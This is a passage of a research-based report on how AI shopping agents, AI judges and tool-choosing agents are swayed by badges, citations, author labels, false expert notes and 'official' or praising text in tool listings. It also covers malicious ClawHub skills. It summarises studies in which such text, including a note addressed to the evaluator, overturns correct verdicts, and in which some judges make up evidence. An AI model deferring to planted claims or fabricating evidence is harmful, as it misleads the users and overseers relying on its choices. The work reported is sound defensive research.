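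Stronger claims also had more influence. "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 1.3% to GPT-4o, while claims of over 10,000 and over 100,000, which also called the product a best-seller, were worth 12.9% and 21.4%. A dishonest seller can claim the larger number as easily as the smaller one. In a separate test, the effects of different cues roughly added up when combined, so a seller could increase the advantage by using several. That test covered only six product pairs and could have missed moderate interactions between cues.

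Buecheler and colleagues compare their method with concurrent work by Chu and Hou, who express the effect of an authority cue as the rise in rating, price discount or multiple of the review count that would have the same effect. Chu and Hou measured the effects of cues and prices in separate experiments and matched them afterwards. In Buecheler and colleagues' audit, the agent had to weigh the cue against a higher price in the same choice, which measures more directly what it would pay for the cue.

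### Why models are hard to compare

The seven models differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B chose whichever product came first in about 97% of trials, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of cues. The table shows the other six models' results for the headphones.

| Model | "Recommended by audio experts" | Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | How often it chose the dearer of two identical products at a 10% premium |
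|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 12.9% | 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.0% | 9.8% | 18% |
| Nova Micro | 1.9% | over 110% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1% |

A price-equivalent depends on the agent's price sensitivity as well as on the cue, so Claude Sonnet's lower price-equivalents don't by themselves show that cues affect it much less than they affect GPT-4o. In a simple model, the price-equivalent is the cue's effect on a product's score divided by the agent's price sensitivity. Suppose a cue adds 2 points to a product's score for each of two agents, but each 1% increase in price lowers the score by 0.1 points for one agent and 1 point for the other. The price-equivalents are then 20% and 2%.

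Buecheler and colleagues think this explains Claude Sonnet's low figure. When prices were equal, every model in the table chose the product with the expert sentence in at least 75% of trials, so the sentence did influence Claude Sonnet. They conclude that its choices change sharply with price. The last column can't confirm this because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet both rejected nearly every 10% premium, so any difference between them must appear at smaller premiums.

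In one ACES test, seven of eight identical products had the same price and the eighth was 1% cheaper. GPT-4o failed to choose the cheaper one in 26% of trials, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed in 64%, so the comparison depends heavily on the model version.

Nova Micro, by contrast, kept choosing the product with the best-seller badge even at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products almost half the time, so the badge's very high price-equivalent mainly reflects the model's indifference to price.

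A price-equivalent of 19.8% means that the agent may pay that much extra because of a sentence, either because it gives the sentence too much weight or because it gives price too little. The difference hardly matters to the buyer, but it matters more to a developer, who needs to know which of the two to fix.

The audit can reliably separate strong cues from weak ones, but its percentages are not exact enough to distinguish 13% from 15%. For GPT-4o, the expert sentence was worth 25.7% when the product came first and 13.1% when it came second. Rephrasing the request moved the figures for strong cues by up to about 8 percentage points, and results for the best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across the six pairs of headphones. The researchers also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. Its price-equivalent for the same best-seller claim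 rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when they supplied the product details as structured data.

The price rises in ACES are much larger, up to 138%, but they aren't directly comparable with those in the audit, because the ACES products differed in brand, rating and many other ways, so price was only one consideration. According to the fitted equation, a 10% price rise would reduce a small seller's sales to GPT-4.1 by about 14%. In the audit, the two products were identical apart from the cue, and GPT-4o almost never accepted a 10% premium without one. A badge is therefore worth more to a seller whose product is hard to compare with others.

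Both studies report figures only for models older than the leading models of December 2026. Neither study randomised a named certification such as an organic label or a SOC 2 report, so the studies can't show whether agents respond more strongly to a real certificate than to an unverified sentence, or whether agents would notice a false certificate.

### When following a badge is reasonable

Products that experts recommend or that many people buy may be better on average, so a high price-equivalent does not prove that an agent has made a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of influence, not of irrational bias.

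A buyer can use the likelihood ratio to calculate a reasonable premium for a seal. In the earlier example of 1,000 laptop shops, where the seal had a ratio of 5, shops with the seal had a 95% chance of being good, compared with 69% for shops without it. Suppose headphone sellers follow the same pattern and buying from a bad one costs the buyer $100. The seal reduces the chance of that loss by 26 percentage points, so it is worth $26. On a $130 pair, that is a 20% premium, almost exactly what GPT-4o would pay for the expert sentence.

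But the same premium is a pure loss if the ratio is 1. If the ratio is 0.5, as in the bottom row of the earlier table, the agent should demand a discount of more than $17 before buying from the seller with the seal. An agent that learned from its training data that endorsements usually indicate quality could not distinguish these cases using the sentence alone.

The message about returns is different because both products carried the same information. If 9 out of 10 buyers keep a product, 1 out of 10 returns it. GPT-4o therefore made an error in being willing to pay 22.3% more for the positive wording. Llama-3.3-70B did not make this error, since its price-equivalent was zero. Not every change of wording misled GPT-4o, which paid nothing extra when the researchers restated a percentage as a fraction.

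### What a seller would pay for a badge

A price-equivalent can be converted into the most that a seller would pay for a badge. Suppose two sellers offer identical headphones at $130 and AI agents buy 10,000 pairs a year, 5,000 from each. One seller gets a badge and raises its price by the badge's price-equivalent. Agents still choose it half the time, so it sells the same 5,000 pairs and keeps the extra money:

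yearly value = price-equivalent × unit price × units sold

If a badge had the same effect as the sentences in the audit, its value would be:

| Agent and equivalent sentence | Extra per pair | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, expert recommendation | $25.74 | $128,700 |
| GPT-4o, best-seller with over 10,000 customers | $16.77 | $83,850 |
| Claude Haiku, expert recommendation | $5.20 | $26,000 |
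| Claude Sonnet, expert recommendation | $2.08 | $10,400 |

Website seals usually cost between $2,500 and $75,000 a year, according to Lins and colleagues. Even the most expensive seal would be worth buying if all the agents behaved like GPT-4o, but only the cheaper ones would be if they behaved like Claude Sonnet. If agents made only 1% of the purchases, a seal would be worth $1,287 by the same calculation even if they all behaved like GPT-4o, which is less than the cheapest seal costs.

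This calculation can greatly underestimate what a badge is worth. Buecheler and colleagues argue that a seller can profit from a cue only as far as it supports a higher price. But a seller could also keep its price at $130 and sell more. Among the six models, the lowest rate of choosing the headphones with the expert sentence at equal prices was 75%. At that rate, the seller would sell 7,500 pairs instead of 5,000 and, at $30 profit a pair, earn an extra $75,000. Even with an agent as price-sensitive as Claude Sonnet, the seller would gain about seven times as much from the extra sales as from raising the price.

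The advantage disappears once both sellers have a badge, and agents split their purchases evenly again. Neither seller gains, but each keeps paying for the badge because dropping it would mean losing customers. As in Edelman's model of why bad seals survive, this decision doesn't depend on the quality of the product.

Sellers can also add an unverified claim for free. If agents give it as much weight as a real certificate, an honest seller has little reason to pay for the certificate. One remedy is to make sellers pay for false claims. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers misstated the quality of their products when buyer ratings were the only check on them. They did so less when they could attach a warrant, a deposit that goes to the buyer if the buyer successfully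 challenges the claim. The buyer pays a small fee to make a challenge.

The deposit has to be large enough to make lying unprofitable. Suppose good headphones cost $80 to make, bad ones cost $40, and anything advertised as good sells for $130. An honest seller earns $50 a pair and a dishonest one earns $90, so lying gains $40. If every buyer of bad headphones challenges the claim, any deposit above $40 is enough. If only half do, the deposit has to be above $80. An honest seller gets the deposit back, so the warrant costs it little. But buyers in the simulation always learned the true quality after the purchase, which is realistic for headphones but much less so for a shop's privacy or security.

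## How AI judges respond to credentials and named sources

AI judges evaluate answers, papers and programs rather than products, but these can come with credentials too. A judge usually either picks the better of two answers to a question, which is called pairwise comparison, or scores a single answer, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, note that scores are easier to sway when the judge has no reference answer to compare with.

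An AI judge may see a credential in three places. The answer may cite a book, the metadata may name the author's university or the publisher, or a separate note may claim that an expert has checked the work.

### Invented references

Ye and colleagues took 150 pairs of answers and had a language model add an invented book, quotation or web address to the weaker answer in each pair. The citation did not improve the answer, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Because judges' verdicts sometimes vary at random, the researchers also repeated the comparisons without changing anything.

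| Judge | Verdicts that changed with an invented citation | Verdicts that changed on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% |

The citations clearly influenced ChatGPT, but their effect on GPT-4-Turbo was hardly larger than random variation. Web addresses had less effect than books or quotations. *Style Outweighs Substance*, also published in 2024, found no such weakness in a GPT-4o-mini judge. When answers were padded with references, the judge often called the references unnecessary and marked the answers down for them.

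Newer judges have not clearly improved. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on Ye and colleagues' altered answers. Citations to invented books changed 29% to 33% of their verdicts, and invented web addresses changed 27% to 32%. These figures include random changes and changes from wrong to right. But Opus 5.5 picked the better answer in 89% of unaltered pairs across the study's bias tests. If the citation pairs were no harder than the rest, at most 11% of its verdicts could have changed from wrong to right. Invented books changed 31% of its verdicts, so at least 20% would have changed from right to wrong.

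Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, report much smaller effects. They counted only changes from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Invented authority overturned 3.1% of correct verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.6% for o4-mini and 28.2% for the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, they first had Gemini 2.5 Pro re-judge the altered pairs and dropped those where its verdict no longer matched the human preference, which left 380 of 500. This removed pairs whose real quality had changed, but it also removed any pair in which the citation had led Gemini to the wrong verdict, so the reported figures are probably too low.

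Claims about other people's opinions had more effect on some of the same judges. When the prompt included a claim that a majority preferred the worse answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 19.5% of its correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues did not filter these pairs, so filtering may explain part of the difference from 3.1%.

### Labels that name the author

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI judges saw answers with labels stating who had written them. They favoured experts over other humans, humans over language models, and language models over unknown authors. Their written explanations never mentioned the labels, so reading the explanations alone would not have revealed the influence. The influence of invented citations was easier to detect in Ye and colleagues' examples, because the judges openly praised the citations.

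*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses texts of matched quality to separate the effect of the displayed label from that of the real author. The label significantly changed the judges' scores, but the real author had no significant effect.

*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) suggests that subtracting a label's average effect from every score would work poorly for some judges. It estimates that 62% of the label bias persists from one document to the next for Argon, 57% for Sol and 19% for Sonnet, so a fixed correction would miss most of Sonnet's bias.

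### Preferences for named sources

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied "latent source preferences", their term for a model's tendency to favor information because of the name attached to it. They tested 12 mostly small models from six providers, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, for preferences among news outlets, research venues and online shops.

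To separate the effect of a source's name from that of its content, researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet to each, and asked the model which story had higher journalistic standards. They varied the order and compared every pair of outlets, so an outlet whose name made no difference would win about 50% of the time. They ran similar tests with research papers and products, and also asked the models directly which sources they preferred.

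The larger models had strong and mostly similar preferences, while the smallest had weak ones. The models' answers to direct questions about their preferences often differed from their choices, so a developer cannot rely on a judge's own account of how it treats sources.

Many of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and medicine, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other preferences made less sense. Some models favored news sources with fewer followers, and models treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

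The form of a source's name also affected models' preferences. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the organisation's X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this by using a name that resembles a trusted one.

The two texts were equivalent, so the 96% rate does not show that the name would outweigh a real difference in quality. Similarly, counting shopping agents' choices at equal prices does not show how large a price difference a badge would offset.

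Khan and colleagues therefore also tested articles that really differed. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose among a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models selected, and right-leaning articles did better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. Telling the models not to favor any source barely reduced the effect and sometimes increased it.

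Instructions worked better in a test with real offers from Amazon sellers. Most of these sellers are not well known, so the models had to rely on prices, ratings and delivery times. When told to prioritise price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4% without guidance. When told to prioritise speed, it chose the fastest delivery 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. An instruction to minimise cost specifies what to compare, whereas a model told "do not be biased" has to work out which part of its judgement to discard.

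The models also put more weight on ratings and price than Amazon's algorithm for choosing the default seller, which heavily favored offers that Amazon sold or shipped. An AI judge that prefers some sources can still serve a buyer better than a platform that favors itself.

### Papers with a changed affiliation

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They kept each paper the same but changed the author's university, using eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones.

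The models gave both versions the same whole-number rating in 65% to 97% of comparisons. When the ratings differed, every model favored the highly ranked university more often. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite showed the largest gap. Among papers the conference had rejected, it rated the version from the highly ranked university higher in 26.9% of comparisons and the other version higher in 7.6%.

The researchers also calculated an average rating from the probabilities that a model gave to each possible score. On accepted papers, Ministral 8B's whole-number ratings were tied 94.2% of the time, but its average rating was higher for the stronger university in 68.6% of comparisons and for the weaker one in 26.6%. This shows a consistent preference, though not necessarily a large one, since a difference of 0.01 was enough to count as higher.

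Small preferences matter most for borderline papers. Among papers that had been rejected, one model, QwQ-32B, accepted 21.4% when they came from a stronger university and 17.5% when they came from a weaker one. Among papers that had been accepted, it rejected 3.2% from the stronger university and 7.9% from the weaker one. The models also tended to favor senior researchers over undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at leading venues over authors with none.

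Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, found a smaller effect when GPT-4o-mini played both editor and reviewer. They used ten published papers, 40 invented authors and four universities, and collected 402,500 responses. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a less prestigious nearby university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. The effect on the editor's score remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but the effect on rejections was only just significant before correction. Since a leading journal had already accepted all ten papers, few were close to rejection.

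Naming an author mattered more than which university the author came from. The reviewer's rejection rate was 1.7 percentage points lower for papers with a named author than for anonymous papers, and even authors from the less prestigious universities did better than anonymous ones.

Human reviewers have similar preferences. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. Their own study had no human reviewers assess the same papers, so it cannot show whether the model is more biased than people. In hiring, training that reduces demographic bias in AI screeners may leave their preference for prestigious education in place, according to research summarised in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

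Howell and colleagues recommend hiding identities, which they expect to work better than instructions to be fair. But deleting the author's name may not be enough. GPT-4o-mini could initially identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, and the researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

### A false note from an expert

An AI judge that can only read a text may rely on credentials because it cannot check the content. If so, giving it tools should solve the problem. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether another AI agent had completed a task.

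The four judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge first evaluated a task three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. It then evaluated the task three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Automated tests determined the correct verdict. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts.

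In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but deferred to the "expert" and marked the work as failed. The two Claude models' harmful reversals were mostly of this kind. In 67% of Sonnet's and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before abandoning it. The other two judges more often stopped investigating too early or made up evidence.

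The note's wording made a large difference. In a related test with Sonnet, notes attributed to a domain expert had the most effect and notes attributed to an earlier AI judge had the least. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts.

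A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% of its correct verdicts to 5%. But it also reduced helpful reversals, in which a true note corrected a mistake, from 30% of its wrong verdicts to 12%. Let a be the share of disagreements with the note in which the judge is right. The warning improves accuracy if

13 × a > 18 × (1 − a)

which means that a must be above 58%. A good judge facing unreliable notes should therefore get the warning, while a weak judge working with competent human reviewers may do better without it.

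Some judges handle such claims well when they appear inside the answer. Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading, then added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end of wrong answers. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of correct verdicts by Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer. But the note reversed 23.3% of correct verdicts by Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 49.0% by a similar model, Mercury-Decide.

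### When relying on a credential is reasonable

A judge that cannot check an answer may be right to rely on an expert. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions with an added line saying which answer a person of a certain rank favored. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but like a judge, they had to choose between their own reasoning and someone else's authority.

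On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.3% of the time by itself. Its accuracy rose to 92.4% when a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer and fell to 18.7% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. If the physician is right with probability p, the model's expected accuracy is

92.4% × p + 18.7% × (1 − p)

This exceeds 54.3% if p is above about 48%. A real physician would probably do better than that, so a genuine endorsement should help this model, but a line that anyone could have typed may not.

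The affiliation experiments are harder to interpret. Holding a paper's content constant shows that a credential influenced the judge, but it doesn't show that the influence was a mistake. Howell and colleagues argue that prestige carried no information in their study because the papers were identical, but the model didn't know that. It could not rerun a laboratory experiment, and a university's record might be evidence of whether the reported data are sound. The influence is a mistake if the rubric covers only qualities the judge can see in the text, such as clarity, because the author's university is then irrelevant. The reversals in Brown and colleagues' experiment were clearly mistakes, since the judges had decisive evidence available and often found it.

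An experiment could tell these cases apart by giving the judge the credential's track record and varying what the judge can check. Suppose the judge estimates the chance that a software fix works. Half of all fixes work, and a human reviewer approves 80% of the working ones and 20% of the broken ones, so approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. The judge sees only approved fixes.

| What the judge knows | Correct estimate | Fault if the estimate is different |
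|---|---|---|
| The approval is genuine, and there is no way to test the fix | 80% | Gives a useful credential too much or too little weight |
| The approval is genuine, but a decisive test is available and the fix fails it | 0% | Does not run the test, or runs it and defers to the reviewer |
| The reviewer checked only the spelling in the comments, which is unrelated to whether the fix works | 50% | Treats an irrelevant credential as evidence |
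| Every author adds an approval, whether or not a reviewer gave one | 50% | Trusts an unverified claim |

The first row is essential because a judge that ignored every credential would pass the other three. For the second row, the researchers would also need a record of the judge's actions, because a judge that skips the test needs a different remedy from one that runs it and ignores the result. Brown and colleagues' experiment resembles the second row. Mammen and colleagues' experiment is closer to the first, but they did not tell the models how often each endorser was right, so they had no correct level of trust to compare the models' trust with.

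## Software that relies on signatures, "official" labels and scan results

Operating systems and antivirus programs used credentials to decide which software to trust long before AI agents existed. Their main credential is the digital signature, which very reliably proves a narrow claim. AI agents now choose tools and skills from public directories, where many credentials are much weaker.

### What a signature proves

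To sign its programs, a software publisher creates a public key and a linked private key, which it keeps secret. A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that links the publisher's name to the public key. For each program, the publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with the private key. The user's computer recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they match, someone with the private key signed the file, and it hasn't changed since.

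A signature check does not examine what the program does. A publisher can sign malware, and anyone who steals the publisher's private key can do so in the publisher's name. The LiteLLM attackers similarly used the project's own release credentials, so checking who had published the malicious versions would not have revealed the attack.

Websites use similar certificates, which are tied to a domain name. The padlock that browsers have traditionally shown beside an address means the browser has an encrypted connection to whoever controls that domain. A fraudster can register a domain that resembles a bank's and get a genuine certificate for it, so the padlock also appears on phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords.

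### Signed malware

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, investigated how common such abuse was on Windows. They began with 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers. They excluded adware and other merely unwanted programs, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 antivirus products detected it. By this strict test, they found 189 correctly signed malware files, made with 111 certificates.

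Seventy-five of the certificates had signed harmless programs as well as malware, so the researchers inferred that someone had misused the keys or computers of legitimate publishers. They concluded that certificate authorities had issued another 27 to impostors or shell companies. So in about two thirds of cases, the signature was misleading even though the authority had probably identified the publisher correctly.

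An authority can revoke a certificate once it learns of abuse, but authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates. A trusted timestamp can also keep a signature valid after its certificate expires. When the study appeared, 109 of the 189 malware files still had valid signatures.

On average, a signature may still have been evidence that a file was safe. About 1.5% of the files that Symantec flagged were signed, compared with about 6.6% of all the files in its download records, which suggests a likelihood ratio of more than 4. That figure is rough because the two sets of files do not match exactly, and it is probably too high because antivirus software that trusts signatures will miss some signed malware.

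Kim and colleagues found that 34 antivirus products treated some malware more leniently when it appeared to be signed, even though the signatures were invalid. Two of the companies that make these products confirmed the problem, and one planned to fix it. The products did not check the signatures properly, and they also treated evidence of who signed a file as evidence that the file was safe.

The industry had already announced stricter rules in late 2016, and Microsoft required certificate authorities to follow them from February 2017. Publishers had to keep private keys on secure hardware, and authorities had to check identities more carefully and respond to reports of abuse within two days. At the time of the study, only one of the ten largest authorities followed the rules.

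Abuse has continued since then. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.2 million malicious files with signatures, many of them invalid, and identified 43,286 abused certificates. Four times as many files were signed with stolen keys or under stolen identities in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years. Certificate authorities have become more open about why they revoke certificates, but had revoked only 18% of those used to sign malware. Unlike the counts by Kim and colleagues, these include adware. They do not show what share of all signed software is malicious.

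### How an agent chooses a tool

An AI agent often needs an outside tool, for example to send an email or look up the weather. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and developers list them in public directories called registries. A listing typically includes the name of the server that provides the tool, the tool's name, a description, and a parameter schema, which specifies the inputs the tool accepts.

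*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent typically chooses a tool. A search step retrieves a short list of tools whose listings resemble the user's request. The system copies these listings into the model's prompt, and the model picks a tool without seeing the code behind it.

Providers usually write their own listings, so they can add the word "official" without asking anyone. ISO and IEC call this a declaration, not a certification. Software can check a signature mathematically, but a model can't check the word "official" in a description unless the registry supplies other evidence.

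### Claims in the description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much such claims matter. They gave models 258 requests and two tools with the same function, and added a sentence to one tool's description. They ran each request with the tools in both orders because models tended to choose whichever came first. The table shows how often the model correctly used the tool with the extra sentence, divided by how often it correctly used the other.

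| Claim added to one description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective tool, to be used whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Developed by Google | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |

GPT-4.1 responded to Google's name, but Qwen2.5-7B did not. Both responded far more strongly to an instruction to use the tool. Falsely claiming that a tool was maintained would also have helped a provider more than falsely claiming that a famous developer made it, at least with these two models.

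In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) added "[official]" and other labels to misleading listings. "Certification" in their title means a statistical guarantee about how often a model chooses an acceptable tool. They ran 1,000 trials and calculated the highest success rate still consistent with the results at 95% confidence. About 180 successes, for instance, would give an upper limit of about 20%. Unlike a badge, which is supposed to assure readers that something is good enough, a low upper limit shows that a system performs poorly.

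For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit was 81% without misleading listings, 50% after one round with them and 20% after ten. The last figure understates how often the model chose acceptably in a single round, because a trial counted as a success only if every round's choice was acceptable. A model that chose acceptably in 85% of rounds, independently each time, would succeed in all ten only 20% of the time.

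In one example, a model chose "TimeBridge Pro [official]", a listing with no working tool behind it, over a real booking tool in nine of ten rounds. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the word "official". When the researchers left out the labels and two other changes to the listings, the ten-round limit rose only to 33%, so most of the fall had other causes. The main tests used only small open models.

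### Which part of a listing matters most

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) changed one metadata field at a time to see which fields affected a model's choice of tool. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks, such as sending an email, with 50 requests for each task. The model chose among two, three or five tools, and the researchers rotated the order of the tools.

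They based the variations on real listings. Their collection of 367,174 tool records contained 169 distinct tools named "send_email", with 78 different sets of inputs. They used a conditional logit model, like the one in the mock shop for AI agents, to separate the effect of each field from that of position. The table summarises their estimates for choices among three tools, leaving out the few that the model could not produce.

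| Field changed | Estimates clearly different from zero |
|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 |
| Description | 21 of 30 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 |

The schema also had the largest effects. Among the clear estimates, its median effect size was 3.82, which multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by about 46. The median for the server name was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4.

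Some of this influence is sensible. When the researchers renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, probably because the new name suggests an identification number. Renaming the field "receiver" made much less difference. When the user asked to copy someone on the email and only one tool allowed it, all five models chose that tool even if it came second.

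Choosing a tool for its position in a list is harder to justify. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the one listed first at least 92% of the time. A registry that lists certified tools first could therefore give them a large advantage even if the models ignored the certificate.

Li and colleagues did not test "official" or any other trust label. The weak effect of tool names suggests that a label in the name might matter little, but they compared common names with less common ones and did not test names that claimed authority. A good test of a trust label would, like theirs, keep the schema fixed and rotate the order, but would change only the label.

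### A remedy for registries

Registries could limit the influence of unverified claims by controlling what the agent reads. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested parts of this idea with GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. Each model received a request and two listings and had to call one tool. The main experiment covered 11 kinds of task for nano and three for mini. The table shows the increase in a tool's share of choices, in percentage points, after each addition to its listing.

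| Addition to the listing | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of praise together | 44 | 43 |
| One superlative, such as "world-class" | 31 | 39 |
| A checkable specification | 28 | 40 |
| An endorsement by unnamed software architects | 7 | 24 |

The endorsement is the closest to a badge, and its effect on nano was not statistically significant. More worryingly, a checkable specification helped a tool no more than the word "world-class". Wang calls the main results provisional because independent raters had not finished checking the wording of the phrases. The combined praise also worked on three kinds of task that Wang had held back for a final test, though no single kind of praise had a significant effect there.

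Praise never led either model to choose a tool that did not cover the right region or language. It did have an effect when the tool failed on a numerical limit, such as allowing only three recipients when the user needed to email 120 people and the other tool allowed 500. In such cases, praise for the inadequate tool raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

Wang then presented the same limits as separate fields instead of sentences. The table shows how often nano chose the adequate tool.

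| How the listing stated the limit | With praise for the inadequate tool | Without praise |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence | 49% | 84% |
| In a separate field | 75% | 88% |

Correct choices rose from 49% with the worst arrangement to 88% with the best. Removing the praise alone produced most of this gain, and separate fields then added only four percentage points. For mini, removing the praise helped, but separate fields alone did not. Hiding sales text from the agent therefore looks like the more dependable of the two changes. Wang chose this breakdown after seeing the data, and it rests on four kinds of task for nano and even fewer for some of mini's results.

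Remedies on the agent's side were less reliable. In an earlier exploratory experiment, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of the five models. A "Sponsored" label worked better, lowering the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five.

Providers are unlikely to give up praise voluntarily. Suppose two otherwise equal tools compete, and praise multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by k. If only one provider uses praise, its share is k / (1 + k) and its rival's is 1 / (1 + k). Wang estimates that k is about 23 for nano, which gives shares of 96% and 4%. A provider therefore gains 46 percentage points by adding praise, going from 50% to 96% if its rival doesn't use it and from 4% to 50% if its rival does. Adding praise is profitable unless it costs more than 92% of the value of half the traffic. If both providers use it, each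 ends up with 50% again, like the two headphone sellers who both buy a badge.

Wang recommends that registries show limits as fields, hide sales text and randomise the order of listings, but did not test all three together. A false number in a field would still mislead an agent, so someone would have to check the fields. If the registry checked them, it would become a certifier, and its incentives would matter too.

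Blankenstein and colleagues instead propose filtering out irrelevant tools and choosing at random among the rest. In their tests of seven models, 25% to 37% of choices would have had to change for interchangeable services to be chosen equally often. Random choice removes this favouritism, but it also discards useful evidence. If one of five apparently suitable tools is malicious, the agent will pick it 20% of the time, even if a reliable badge could have distinguished it.

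### Skills and their scan results

An agent skill can do more damage than a misleading description. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with program code, that teaches an agent how to do a task, and the agent may follow it with access to the user's files and accounts. Criminals targeted ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the AI agent program OpenClaw, soon after the registry opened. Koi Research found 341 malicious skills in an early audit of 2,857.

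Marketplaces can attach several kinds of mark to a skill. The table describes a verified-publisher mark in general terms and the other two as OpenClaw explains them for ClawHub.

| Mark | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified-publisher mark | Who controls the account that released the skill | Whether the skill is safe |
| Scan verdict | The result of an automated review: Clean, Suspicious or Malicious | What the skill does when an agent runs it |
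| Skill Card | Who published the skill, where it came from, what it can do and what the scan found | Whether those abilities are acceptable to this user |

An AI model reaches the scan verdict through a process called ClawScan, which considers the findings of three scanners and the skill's origin and history. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus products, a static scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and Nvidia's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive access. ClawHub itself verifies the information on the Skill Card instead of copying the publisher's description. As of May 2026, signatures for skills were only a proposal.

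*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed scan results for 67,453 skills. The authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, so they were studying their own systems. The three scanners rarely agreed. Of the flagged skills, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all those analysed. VirusTotal and SkillSpector flagged 3,286 of the same skills, not many more than the 2,545 expected if their results had been unrelated.

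| ClawScan verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static scanner | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
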